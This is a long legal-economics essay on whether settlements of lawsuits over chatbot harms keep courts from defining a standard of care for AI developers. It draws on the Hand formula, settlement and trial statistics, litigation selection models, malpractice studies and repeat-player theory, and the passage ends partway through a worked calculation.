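# Settled AI Harm Lawsuits and the Legal Standard of Care for AI Developers

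## How courts set a standard of care and what a settlement leaves undecided

The standard of care is the level of caution that the law requires of people and companies whose activities could injure others. A defendant who falls below it and causes harm is negligent and owes the injured person compensation. In the United States, judges have worked out most of this standard case by case, in disputes over ships, railways, medicines and cars, but they have only begun to do so for companies that develop AI. People who blame chatbots for deaths and injuries have sued several of these companies. Some of the most prominent suits have ended in settlements, which are contracts that end a claim, usually for payment and without an admission of fault.

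The argument that these settlements stop courts from deciding what a careful AI developer should do has three premises. High-stakes cases against AI developers settle. Doctrine, the body of rules that courts state in deciding cases and apply to later ones, needs judgments in order to develop. Developers need doctrine to know which safety measures they owe the public. If all three are true, victims may receive money while the law does not develop.

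*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes a version of this argument. It argues that settlement creates a bottleneck for new tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) because the vast majority of viable claims settle before judgment, and that those that do reach judgment can take years or even decades. It also acknowledges that the threat of long litigation and a costly settlement can change how a company behaves without any judgment.

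Each premise therefore needs testing against the record. The largest cases may not settle as often as smaller ones, and judges issue many rulings before a final judgment. Developers may look to statutes, insurers or each other for guidance. Clearer liability might not make them safer either. Ramakrishnan (2026) warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.

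### Negligence and product liability

Suppose a company's AI health assistant tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a common medicine, and the user follows the advice and ends up in hospital. To win a negligence claim, the user must prove four things: that the company owed the user reasonable care (duty), that it failed to take that care, perhaps by releasing the assistant without testing its dosage answers (breach), that this failure led to the overdose (causation), and that the user suffered a loss the law compensates (damage).

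Each of these can be disputed when the defendant is an AI developer. The duty is broad where the harm is physical, but Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A user whom the assistant terrified but did not physically injure might have no claim. Breach is hard to prove because the evidence is in the company's files. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to usually find enough evidence when a model has behaved egregiously, but the cost of the search lowers the settlement they can expect and may deter some from suing.

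Causation involves foreseeability, since courts generally do not hold a defendant liable for a kind of harm that nobody could have anticipated. Whether a harm is foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes it. Wrong medical advice is plainly foreseeable, but a tenfold error about one particular medicine may not be. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that courts should describe the harm broadly when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not give it. Developers know that such failures happen, even if they cannot predict the next one, and a narrow description would let them escape liability altogether.

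The user could also sue under product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, in some forms without proof of carelessness. The user could claim a design defect by arguing that a safer design was available, such as an assistant that checks every dose against a reference table. The user could also claim failure to warn if the company never told users that the assistant makes mistakes with numbers. Both claims depend on the assistant being a "product" in the legal sense. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. However, a federal trial judge let product liability claims go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a chatbot case that later settled.

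### How much care is enough

The best-known answer comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and nobody was on board to notice the leak while nearby tugs could still have saved her. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the appeals judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on three quantities: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent when

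B < P × L

If the health assistant has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a disabling overdose without a dosage check, and one overdose would cause a $6 million loss, the expected loss is 0.05 × $6 million, or $300,000 a year. If a check costs $100,000 a year and removes the risk, the company is negligent to leave it out. If a check at the same price only cut the chance from 5 percent to 1 percent, it would prevent $240,000 of expected loss a year, and the company would still be negligent to leave it out. The formula would not require the company to pay pharmacists $4 million a year to read every answer in order to remove the last $60,000 of expected loss.

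Courts seldom have figures like these, and for a new AI system the developer may not know P either. Hand offered the algebra only to make the idea clearer. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test he used differs somewhat from the one economists later took from him.

Hand's method matters here as much as his formula. He reviewed thirteen earlier decisions, the oldest from 1843 and most of them about vessels whose attendants were absent, and found no general rule. He then ruled narrowly that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless there was an excuse. He left open whether someone had to be aboard at night, because the custom of the harbor might settle it. Courts still treat a departure from industry custom as strong evidence of negligence. Several of the thirteen decisions came from trial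 judges. If all those shipowners had settled, Hand would have had very little to compare his case with.

### From complaint to appeal

A lawsuit can produce rulings at several points, and some carry much more force than others. The user's suit would begin with a complaint, which sets out the allegations. If the parties settle then, before any judge has ruled, the public has only one side's account. Lawyers often settle claims before filing a complaint, which leaves no public record.

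The developer would probably respond with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California's state courts. It asks the judge to end the case early because the alleged facts, even if true, would not make the developer liable. To rule on it, the judge must answer questions of law, such as whether the developer owed this user a duty or whether the assistant is a product. The ruling binds only the parties, and the judge can revisit it later in the case. Other courts may cite it as persuasive precedent but don't have to follow it. If the parties then settle, the ruling stands, but the court never decides whether the allegations were true.

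At this point, the user can appeal more easily than the developer. The user can appeal right away if the judge throws out the whole suit, but if the judge lets it proceed, the developer must normally wait until the case is over, unless it gets permission for an interlocutory appeal (an appeal on a point of law in mid-case). A ruling against a developer is therefore unlikely to reach a higher court if the developer settles soon afterwards. Class actions are a partial exception. *The Public Value of Settlement* (Issacharoff and Klonoff, 2009) notes that since December 1998 federal appeals courts have been able to review at once a decision to grant or refuse class status, largely because class status alone can push a defendant into settling.

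Discovery comes next, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The judge's orders mostly concern who must disclose what, and they bind only the parties. The evidence matters more for the standard of care, because the developer's test results, internal warnings and cost estimates are used to estimate B, P and L. Much of this evidence never enters the public court file, and a settlement during discovery can keep it private permanently.

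Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial that a judge grants when no important fact is really in dispute. The judge's opinion may explain why the developer's precautions were sufficient or, if the developer loses, why a reasonable jury could find them inadequate. Like earlier rulings, the decision binds only the parties, but it applies the law to evidence instead of allegations. A settlement just before the decision prevents what may be the most detailed written account of what the developer did and whether it was careful enough.

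At trial, a jury decides whether the developer was negligent and how much it must pay. The verdict binds the parties and sometimes prevents a losing defendant from reopening the same issue in a later suit, but it does not establish a general rule. Jurors give no reasons, so an observer cannot tell whether they blamed the missing dosage check, the lack of a warning or the company's slow response to complaints. Another jury could hear the same evidence and disagree. The judge's instructions to the jury and rulings on motions after the verdict contain law, but they do not bind other courts either. If the parties settle just before trial, there is no verdict, no such instructions or rulings, and no public testimony.

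Only an appeal produces binding precedent, a ruling that lower courts in the same system must follow, so legal doctrine loses the most when a case settles on appeal. *Precedent Lost* discusses settlements that outsiders engineer to avoid an unfavorable precedent, such as the one in the *Taxman* case, and concludes that courts should treat them like any other settlement. Even a finished appellate ruling can stop being precedent if a higher court vacates it. In *Camreta v. Greene*, a 2011 case about interviewing children who may have suffered abuse, the Supreme Court vacated a Ninth Circuit decision because the dispute had become moot. The decision then had no legal effect, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Important Ruling in Oregon Case* (2011).

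According to a footnote in the same case, *Camreta*, a federal district judge's decision is not binding precedent in another district, in the same district, or even on the same judge in a different case. Tort law is also state law, so a federal court hearing a tort case usually tries to work out what the state's highest court would say. Even a federal appeals court's reading of state law does not bind the state's own judges. Each of the fifty states has its own tort law, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could diverge on AI developers as they have on gun manufacturers. The courts are therefore unlikely to produce a single national standard of care, whether or not cases settle.

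Court rules also encourage settlement at almost every one of these points. Moffitt (2009) gives examples in *Three Things To Be Against ("Settlement" Not Included)*. Federal judges may call pretrial conferences to promote settlement, the federal trial court in Connecticut requires a settlement conference around the close of discovery, and many appeals courts run programs to settle cases after judgment.

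### Fiss and his critics

Legal scholars were debating the drawbacks of settlement long before there were AI cases. In *Against Settlement*, the Yale law professor Owen Fiss (1984) compared it to plea bargaining, arguing that consent is often coerced and justice may not be done. He thought poorer plaintiffs settle for too little because they cannot afford the information needed to predict the result, need the money immediately or cannot pay for litigation. He also argued that "when the parties settle, society gets less than what appears," because judges are public officials whose job is to interpret the law, and a settlement removes an opportunity to do so. Judges cannot create that opportunity themselves, since they can rule only in the cases that people bring them.

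Fiss did not want to force anyone to litigate, and much of his essay concerns school desegregation and other suits to reform public institutions. But his argument also covers cases where there is a genuine social need for an authoritative interpretation of law. Suits against AI developers seem to fit, because courts have yet to resolve many questions about what duty developers owe and whether AI systems count as products.

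Issacharoff and Klonoff reply that settlement greatly helps injured people. They cite the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker, Merck, agreed to pay $4.85 billion to resolve about 50,000 claims after four years of litigation. If every claimant had insisted on a trial, many would have waited far longer. In asbestos cases, some would have died before trial. A company that settles still pays, so it has a reason to be careful. They also think Fiss underestimated plaintiffs' lawyers, whose largest firms can now match corporate defendants.

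They accept that some disputes, such as certain civil rights cases, may need a formal judgment. They see mass injury claims as different because the legal questions are familiar. The questions in a suit over a chatbot are much less familiar, so although their point about compensation holds for AI cases, their assumption that little law is at stake is harder to apply.

Menkel-Meadow (1995), in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, objects that critics of settlement care more about institutions than about the people in the dispute, who may not want their private lives used in a public argument. A bereaved family could reasonably not want a child's messages read out in court. She adds that the parties can agree on things courts do not usually award, such as an apology or a change in future conduct. An AI developer might promise a family to change its product, but that promise would not bind other developers.

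Another reply is that courts already produce plenty of law. Menkel-Meadow reports a warning from the philosopher David Luban, a critic of settlement, that too many opinions would create a "tower of Babel" of conflicting precedents. This is reasonable for car accidents but less persuasive for AI developers, since van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law in 2024 on companies that build general-purpose models, and later suits have only started to fill the gap. The shortage also affects settlements, because, as Moffitt observes, parties judge an offer against what they expect a court would do. With so few rulings, families and developers both have to guess what that would be.

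Finally, early rulings on a changing technology may be bad ones. Judges and juries may lack the expertise to assess a developer's precautions, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that many of the experts who could help them have close ties to AI companies. Ramakrishnan already thinks the case for treating AI models as products is weaker than the first court to rule on it supposed. Lior is less worried, because tort law has adapted to factories, cars and cyberspace, and in the meantime insurance can compensate victims and push companies toward caution.

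A mistaken appellate ruling does more damage than a mistaken trial ruling, because other judges can ignore a trial judge's error, while an appellate error stands until a higher court or a legislature corrects it. The worry about mistaken rulings is therefore a decent reason not to rush the first appeals, but a poor reason to welcome the loss of trial court opinions, which later judges can learn from without having to follow. The adaptation that Lior describes came partly from legislation, especially workers' compensation, but it also required judges to decide cases.

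## How many lawsuits settle and which ones reach trial

Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, found remarkably little evidence for the claim, often repeated by lawyers and scholars, that 95 percent of lawsuits settle. They suggest that the figure may come from a misreading of research by the sociologist H. Laurence Ross on car insurance claims from 1962. Of those claims, 64 percent settled, 4 percent went to trial, and 32 percent closed with neither a trial nor a payment. Counting that last group as settlements raises the settlement rate to 96 percent. The premise that high-stakes suits against AI developers settle therefore needs evidence beyond the 95 percent figure.

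A claim can end when the defendant pays to settle it, the claimant drops it and receives nothing, a judge resolves it on a motion, or the two sides go to trial. A settlement rate depends on which of these endings the researcher can tell apart and on whether the count includes claims that never became lawsuits.

### Settlement rates

Helland and colleagues regard a 2009 study by the Cornell law professor Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers as the most careful count of settlements. It covered about 3,300 cases in two federal trial courts. In one court, 57.7 percent of all cases and 63.8 percent of tort cases settled. In the other, the rates were 71.6 and 87.2 percent. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, put the settlement rate for the United States at around two-thirds and note that in other countries it is often 20 percent or lower. The 23-point gap between the two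 American courts' tort settlement rates is a reason not to apply either rate directly to suits against AI developers.

Even these rates are probably too high. Eisenberg and Lanvers worked from docket sheets, the lists that courts keep of what happens in each case, which explicitly recorded a settlement in only about 22 percent of cases. They inferred a settlement in many others because the plaintiff had voluntarily dismissed the suit, but plaintiffs also do that when they give up. The study classed less than 1 percent of cases as abandoned, which Helland and colleagues consider unrealistically low.

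New York has better records because of a scandal over "ambulance chasing" in the 1920s. After an investigation, the courts began to regulate lawyers who work for a share of the winnings, and since 1957 most such lawyers in New York City have had to file a confidential statement when a claim closes. The statement records whether the claim ended in settlement, abandonment or judgment, and how much the client received. Helland and colleagues got a court order that let them study 292,689 closed claims from Manhattan and the Bronx for 2004 to 2013, including many that never reached a court.

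The table sets their results beside their recalculation of Ross's figures. The New York rows leave out the small share of claims whose outcome is unknown. The court decisions column counts trials and rulings on motions for New York, but only trials for Ross.

| Claims | Settled | Abandoned | Decided in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, all claims | 84.2% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| New York, no suit filed | 76.1% | 21.7% | 0% |
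| New York, suit filed | 91.0% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Ross, all claims | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Ross, suit filed | 51% | 24% | 25% |

Trials are rare in American courts today, which may be all that someone means by saying that cases "always settle." But it is not true that nearly every claimant gets paid. Even in New York, more than one in five of the claimants who never filed a suit gave up. The phrase is closest to the truth for claimants who persist. Excluding claims that were abandoned or whose outcome is unknown, 98.5 percent of the New York claims settled.

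About 13 percent of the federal cases that Eisenberg and Lanvers studied ended with a ruling on a motion to dismiss, a motion for summary judgment or something similar. Such rulings can add to the law without a trial. That figure excludes denied motions, after which many defendants presumably settled. A settlement rate therefore overstates the share of cases that produce no legal ruling.

The number of claims matters as much as the settlement rate, because a new field with few plaintiffs can have too few decisions to develop the law at a rate that would do no harm in an older field. New York courts decided only 1.3 percent of the claims in the sample, but that still came to 3,849 decisions in ten years, enough for lawyers to learn how judges and juries treat a broken hip or a car crash. A hundred suits against AI developers would produce two or three decisions at the rate for New York suits,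 or about thirteen rulings on case-ending motions at the federal rate.

The New York claims were also mostly small. The median settlement was $12,000, and three-quarters were for $37,500 or less, while a suit over a death that a family blames on a chatbot may involve millions. Settlement was just as common among the larger claims. Five percent of settlements and 5 percent of court-decided cases brought in $300,000 or more, so about 98.5 percent of recoveries that large came from settlements. This figure somewhat overstates the settlement rate for large claims, because a plaintiff who sued for millions and lost at trial appears in the data with a recovery of zero.

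### The decline of trials

Trials used to be much more common. Galanter (2004), in *The Vanishing Trial*, calculated that they resolved 11.5 percent of federal civil cases in 1962 and 1.8 percent in 2002. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* (2025) reports that 4.3 percent of cases reached trial in 1990, 1.1 percent in 2010 and 0.4 percent in the year to September 2025. The number of trials fell from 9,263 to 1,681 between 1990 and 2025, although the number of cases that ended each year nearly doubled. Galanter and Frozena (2015) report a similar decline in state courts, where civil trials in a sample of 45 large counties fell from 22,451 in 1992 to 10,813 in 2005.

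The trial rate varies by court. In U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Terminated, by District and Action Taken* (2025), it is 2.5 percent in Delaware, 0.2 percent in neighboring New Jersey and 0.7 percent in eastern Pennsylvania, one of the two districts that Eisenberg and Lanvers studied.

The official tables record the stage at which a case ended, so none of these figures is a settlement rate. A case that ended before the pretrial stage may have been settled, dropped by the plaintiff, or dismissed by a judge. If judges now dismiss cases that juries once heard, trials become rarer without any more settlements, and judges may write opinions explaining outcomes that juries would have decided without giving reasons. The public examination of evidence before a jury has plainly declined. That is a real loss for the standard of care, because at trial witnesses explain under oath which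 precautions a company considered and why it rejected them.

### Why any case goes to trial

A trial costs both sides money that they could share by settling, so a theory of litigation has to explain why trials happen. The best-known explanation is George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). It builds on an earlier model by the economists William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould, in which a case goes to trial when the two sides disagree enough about who will win.

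Suppose that the user who took the overdose sues the developer for $10 million, that a trial would cost each side $0.5 million, and that settling costs nothing. The user believes she has a 50 percent chance of winning, so she expects $5 million from a trial, less her costs, and will accept no less than $4.5 million. The developer puts her chance at 30 percent. It expects to lose $3 million and spend $0.5 million on the trial, so it will pay at most $3.5 million. The case goes to trial because the least she will accept is more than the developer will pay.

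If the developer instead put her chance of winning at 45 percent, it would pay up to $5 million to settle. Any settlement between $4.5 million and $5 million would leave both sides better off than a trial, and under the model's assumptions they would agree on one.

In general, let J be the sum at stake, Pp the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning and Pd the defendant's estimate of that same chance. Cp and Cd are the two sides' trial costs, and Sp and Sd are their costs of settling. The plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum when

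Pp × J − Cp + Sp > Pd × J + Cd − Sd

Writing C for the combined costs of trial and S for the combined costs of settling, and dividing by J, this becomes

Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J

In the overdose case, the right-hand side is $1 million divided by $10 million, or 10 percentage points. The case would settle if the two estimates differed by less than 10 points, but they differ by 20, so it goes to trial. If settling cost each side $0.1 million, it would save less money compared with a trial, and the threshold would fall to 8 points.

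Whether a case reaches trial depends on how much the two sides disagree about the likely result, not on how uncertain that result is. Two sides who both give the plaintiff a 50 percent chance of winning will settle, because they agree on what the case is worth. A plaintiff who puts her chance at 90 percent and a developer who puts it at 88 percent will also settle, for between $8.5 million and $9.3 million, and no court would describe what the developer did wrong.

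The formula also predicts that large cases will go to trial more often than small ones, unless trial costs rise in proportion to the stakes. If the sum at stake rose to $100 million and trial costs stayed the same, a difference of more than one percentage point would be enough to cause a trial. Costs do rise with the stakes, but not necessarily in proportion. The formula assumes that neither side minds risk and that both have the same amount at stake. But a bereaved family may well prefer a certain payment to a gamble, and a developer that expects similar suits may pay extra to avoid an unfavorable rule.

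### Close cases and the fifty-percent prediction

Priest and Klein added an explanation for the disagreement. They place every negligence dispute on a line, with the most careful defendants on the left and the most careless on the right. The legal standard is a point on that line, and courts find for the plaintiff in every dispute to its right and for the defendant in every dispute to its left. Both sides know where the standard is, but each makes a random error in judging where their dispute lies.

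If the plaintiff's best guess puts her dispute exactly on the standard, she gives herself a 50 percent chance of winning, allowing for error. The defendant, whose guess is one standard deviation further to the left, gives her a 16 percent chance. The 34-point difference is far above the 10-point threshold in the overdose case, so they go to trial. If both guesses were two standard deviations further to the left, the plaintiff would give herself a 2.2 percent chance and the defendant would give her 0.1 percent. Their guesses would be just as far apart on the line, but their estimates of her chance would differ by only about 2 points, so they would not go to trial.

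Close cases are therefore the most likely to reach judgment. The parties choose which disputes to settle, so the cases that reach judgment differ from disputes as a whole, which is called a selection effect. This one would be fairly fortunate for the development of law, because a judge deciding whether an AI developer must check dosage answers learns more from a case about a developer who did some checking than from a case about one who did none.

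The model assumes that the strictness of the legal standard is known, but courts have yet to decide how strict the standard is for AI developers. An unclear standard could lead to more trials if plaintiffs expect a strict rule and developers expect a lenient one. It could also leave both sides equally unsure, and they would then settle.

The same model leads to Priest and Klein's most famous claim, that as the two sides get better at judging their cases, plaintiffs should win close to half of all trials, whatever the law requires and however careful defendants generally are. Only disputes very near the standard then produce enough disagreement for a trial, and roughly as many of these fall on one side of the standard as on the other. The claim holds only when both sides have equal stakes. If the defendant has more to lose, it will settle more of the cases it might lose, and plaintiffs will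 win less than half of those that go to trial.

Researchers have argued about this prediction for four decades, partly because it can be read in two ways. One reading is that the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50 percent as the parties' errors shrink toward zero. Lee and Klerman proved in 2016 that this is true under Priest and Klein's assumptions, but nobody can observe the limit directly because parties who made no errors would never go to trial. Priest and Klein thought American courts came close to that limit because they saw that only about 1 percent of cases went to trial and inferred that the rest settled. People make the same mistake with Ross's figures. The settlement rate is nearer two-thirds, so the parties must be misjudging their cases fairly often.

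On the other, weaker reading, the win rate at trial is closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute went to trial. That is true for only some distributions of disputes, and testing it requires knowing who would have won the cases that settled.

Most studies have ignored these difficulties and simply checked whether plaintiffs win half of all trials, and nearly all of these studies found that plaintiffs do not. In New York, plaintiffs won 29 percent of the cases that courts decided. The best evidence for the prediction comes from the economist Joel Waldfogel. He found in 1995 that the win rate was very close to 50 percent where about a tenth of cases went to trial, but could be far from 50 percent where trials were more common.

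### When one side knows more

In a rival explanation that appeared at almost the same time, one party knows the strength of the case and the other does not, rather than both making honest errors. Ivan P'ng and Lucian Bebchuk developed the best-known version in 1983 and 1984.

In the overdose case, suppose half of the developers facing such suits were careless and know they have a 70 percent chance of losing. The other half took more care and know their chance of losing is 20 percent. The user cannot tell which kind she is suing, and she makes one final settlement demand. To avoid a trial, a careless developer would pay up to $7.5 million and a careful one up to $2.5 million. Each limit is the developer's expected loss plus the cost of trial.

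If the plaintiff demands $2.5 million, every developer pays. If she demands $7.5 million, careless developers pay and careful ones go to trial, where she can expect an average award of $2 million, minus $0.5 million in costs. The higher demand brings her $4.5 million on average, so she makes it. Because only careful developers go to trial, plaintiffs win 20 percent of trials, rather than the 45 percent they would win if every case were tried.

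Nobody in this example is too optimistic, and the win rate does not tend toward 50 percent. If the more careful developers had a 40 percent chance of losing, plaintiffs would still demand $7.5 million and would win 40 percent of the trials. Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that "any frequency of plaintiff victory at trial is possible," depending on the mix of defendants. Keith Hylton showed in 1993 that the better-informed side would generally win more often.

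The two theories have different consequences for a standard of care. If Priest and Klein are right, courts see the borderline cases. If settlement instead depends on private information, and defendants hold most of it, courts mainly see defendants with good defenses. Judges would then explain why a company's precautions were sufficient more often than why they fell short, and cases involving the worst conduct would settle without a judicial opinion.

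The private-information account seems to fit AI developers well at the start of a suit, when most of the evidence is still in their own files. Discovery reduces the developer's information advantage. A case that settles after the plaintiff's lawyers have read the internal documents is closer to the situation Priest and Klein described, in which both sides have much of the evidence and weigh it differently.

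### What tried cases reveal about the rest

Klerman and Lee's 2025 review of the theory and its tests concludes that Priest and Klein's most basic claim, that cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes, has held up under almost every model and in most of the data. The fifty-percent prediction has only modest support.

They describe David Studdert and Michelle Mello's 2007 study of medical malpractice as perhaps the best test. Studdert and Mello had experts review insurers' files on both settled and tried claims. Trials resolved 10 percent of the claims that involved a medical error and 23 percent of those that did not. Claims involving an error were thus less than half as likely to go to trial, as the private-information account predicts when doctors know more than patients. Unequal stakes could also explain the difference, because losing a trial also harms a doctor's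 reputation.

A more unusual test comes from thirteenth-century England, where victims could prosecute crimes privately and settle with the accused. For a time judges ignored the settlements and took jury verdicts anyway, so Klerman could compare verdicts in settled and unsettled cases. Juries found the accused guilty in 82 percent of cases in one group and 37 percent in the other, but two later papers that Klerman co-wrote differ on which group had the higher rate.

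The New York data are the main exception. Settlements there averaged $89,168, while court decisions averaged $92,534, including the many cases in which plaintiffs won nothing. If defendants had settled the strong claims and fought the weak ones, the average settlement should have been clearly higher than the average court decision. Helland and colleagues say there may have been little selection in which cases settled, or opposite effects could have cancelled out because defendants were better informed in some cases and plaintiffs in others.

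Evidence on how the size of a claim affects its chance of reaching trial is also mixed. In a 1999 study of the US Tax Court, Leandra Lederman found that disputes over larger sums were more likely to go to trial. The Priest-Klein formula predicts this when costs rise more slowly than stakes, but tax disputes with the government are very different from injury suits.

Priest and Klein went further and argued that the selection of cases for trial is so strong that one can infer nothing from win rates about the law or the quality of cases. Klerman and Lee disagree, citing a study of job discrimination suits by Peter Siegelman and John Donohue, who expected workers to bring weaker claims during recessions, when new jobs are hard to find. The plaintiffs' win rate at trial did fall in recessions, so it still provided some information about all the claims brought, even though the parties chose which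 ones to settle.

Win rates are therefore more useful for comparisons than for measuring how many defendants were careless. If plaintiffs won 30 percent of trials against AI developers in one period and 50 percent in the next, with similar costs and settlement practices, that would suggest that the law, the juries or the claims had changed. With only a handful of trials, the comparison would be unreliable. A 30 percent win rate on its own would not mean that 70 percent of developers had taken reasonable care. In the overdose example, plaintiffs won 20 percent of trials even though half of all developers were careless.

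### Whether malpractice settlements follow the merits

If nearly all claims settle, it matters a lot whether careless defendants pay more than careful ones. Medical malpractice is the best field for studying this, because insurers keep files on the claims they settle, and independent doctors can judge the care from those files.

In *Settlement Out of Court*, Danzon and Lillard (1983) studied 5,832 claims against doctors and hospitals that insurers had closed in 1974 and 1976. Patients dropped 43 percent of the claims without payment and settled 51 percent. Just under 7 percent went to a verdict, and patients won 28 percent of those. The average winning verdict was $102,000 and the average settlement was $26,000. Critics of malpractice law took differences like these as a sign that payment was arbitrary, since patients seemed to get good settlements for claims that juries would reject.

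Danzon and Lillard offered another explanation, that the claims reaching each stage differ. They could not observe the minimum each patient would accept or the maximum each insurer would pay, so they inferred both from how each claim ended. They took a dropped claim to mean that the patient expected to gain nothing by continuing, and a trial to mean that the patient's minimum exceeded the insurer's maximum. From this they estimated what every claim would have been worth before a jury.

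Payment depended on what a court would probably have done. On average, claims settled for 74 percent of what the patient would likely have been awarded after winning at trial. Patients' estimated chance of winning at trial was between 57 and 77 percent for claims that settled and between 39 and 53 percent for claims they dropped, depending on assumptions about costs and bargaining. Greater losses in the cases that went to trial accounted for most of the explained gap between verdicts and settlements.

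These numbers depend heavily on the model. The files contained little direct evidence of negligence, and when Danzon and Lillard estimated the chance of winning from case characteristics alone, they got 22 percent for settled claims, which they considered implausibly low. They then estimated it indirectly from the settlement amounts.

In the same study, claims with more at stake were more likely to go to a verdict, as the theory predicts when trials have high fixed costs. The difference was small, with a predicted share of 4.9 percent for temporary injuries and 7.5 percent for permanent total disability. In a simulation that cut both sides' litigation costs by 30 percent, the share of claims going to a verdict rose only from 5.6 to 6.9 percent.

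Later researchers had better evidence on the quality of care. *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements* (Peters, 2007) reviewed more than a dozen studies, most of which compared settlements with experts' ratings of the claims. Patients with weak claims were paid in 10 to 20 percent of cases, usually a heavily reduced amount. The rate was generally 40 to 65 percent for toss-up claims and 85 to 90 percent for strong ones. In the most recent study, Studdert and colleagues randomly selected 1,452 claims from five insurers and had specialists rate each on a six-point scale. The chance of payment rose with each step.

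In a prominent 1996 study, however, the Harvard group, which had studied negligence in New York hospitals, reported that the merits of a claim were unrelated to whether it settled. Peters gives several reasons to discount this finding. The study included very few settled claims, and reviewers could rate a claim only as "negligent" or "not negligent," which forced close cases into one group or the other. When two reviewers disagreed, the researchers counted the claim as not negligent, so payments on evenly balanced claims looked like payments on baseless ones.

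Some mismatch between ratings and payments is unavoidable. Experts who judge the same professional work disagree about a quarter of the time, according to research that Peters cites, and many doctors are reluctant to call a colleague negligent even when the care was clearly wrong. A payment on a claim that a reviewer rated as weak may also reflect evidence the reviewer never saw.

Peters finds that defendants usually benefit when settlements depart from the merits. For toss-up claims worth $10 million each if they succeed, a fair settlement would be about $5 million per claimant. In practice, about half of such claimants receive nothing, and the others accept a discount. Even if the half who are paid got $5 million each, the average payment across all claimants would be $2.5 million, half of what the claims were worth. Peters attributes the defendants' advantage to their greater tolerance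 for risk, better information and more experienced lawyers.

Danzon and Lillard, by contrast, estimated that settlements were much closer to the most the insurer would pay than to the least the patient would accept. Peters has the stronger evidence, because the later studies compared payments with direct ratings of care, while Danzon and Lillard warned that their estimate might depend on their model's assumptions. If AI developers have the same bargaining advantages as malpractice insurers, their settlements will give them less reason to be careful than the strength of the claims would justify.

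The malpractice results also depend on a standard that existed before the negotiations began. Courts traditionally required doctors to follow the customary practice of other doctors in the same specialty and locality. A surgeon reading a closed file can ask whether other surgeons would have done the same, and an insurer can ask what juries awarded for similar injuries. Danzon and Lillard concluded that the standard courts apply carries through to settlements, and noted that the few cases that reach a verdict set the precedents for later bargaining. Lawyers negotiating over a chatbot's answers have no established custom or body of verdicts to consult, so there is less reason to expect their settlements to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

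## Asbestos and tobacco: what a repeat defendant gains by settling or refusing to

In the overdose example, the developer weighed a settlement against the cost of a single trial. A company with millions of users must also consider that a judgment for one user may encourage others to sue and give their lawyers a ruling to cite. Asbestos and cigarette companies faced this problem for much of the twentieth century. Johns-Manville, the leading American asbestos company, quietly paid some of its first claimants, while the cigarette companies refused to pay anyone.

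### Repeat players

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, divided litigants into "one-shotters," who rarely go to court, and "repeat players," who go often. A crash victim is a one-shotter, and the opposing insurer is a repeat player. The repeat player knows the specialists, keeps better records and can survive an occasional large loss. It can also benefit in later cases from a favorable rule set in this one. A one-shotter will probably never need the rule again, so she has good reason to trade the chance of setting a favorable precedent for more money.

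Galanter therefore expected repeat players to settle cases likely to produce rules that hurt them and to try or appeal cases likely to produce rules that help them. Precedents would come to favor repeat players even if every judge were fair, because judges can rule only on cases the parties don't settle.

One example comes from Stewart Macaulay's study of car dealers who sued manufacturers under a federal law requiring good faith. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling that would guide its staff in later dealings. It could settle the cases where the facts favored the dealer and fight the rest. Most dealers cared more about money than about precedents, so the courts heard a run of cases in which the facts favored the manufacturers.

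The US government is a less convincing second example. It appealed only a tenth of the defeats it could have taken to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of its appeals, but appellants in general won about two-thirds, so choosing carefully seems to have gained it little. It did much better than other litigants in cases it had not selected, where it was defending judgments that its opponents had appealed.

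Galanter was cautious about how far repeat players control the law. They cannot fight every case, and most lawsuits involve no disagreement about what the rule is. Their employees also have their own interests. Ross, cited earlier on car insurance claims, found that insurers took some large cases to trial when settling would have been better for them, because approving a huge payment could damage an employee's career. Where lawyers share settlement amounts, a settlement also has some of the effect of a precedent.

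A claimant who wants something other than money is also harder to settle with. In a Detroit survey that Galanter cites, 31 percent of people who had suffered discrimination had wanted justice or a vindication of their rights, compared with no more than 9 percent of people with landlord, neighborhood, shopping or public agency problems. A family that blames a chatbot for a child's death may be closer to the discrimination group.

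*The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that a large body of research has confirmed that repeat players do relatively well. However, much of that research compares organizations with individuals. Organizations also tend to have more money and better lawyers, so their success does not prove that it came from choosing which cases to settle.

### What a precedent is worth

Suppose the developer in the overdose example expects similar suits. If it loses this one, later claims will cost it another $40 million. If it wins, it will save $10 million because some of those claims will never come. It still puts its chance of losing at 30 percent, and the average cost of going to trial is now

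0.3 × ($10 million + $40 million) − 0.7 × $10 million + $0.5 million = $8.5 million

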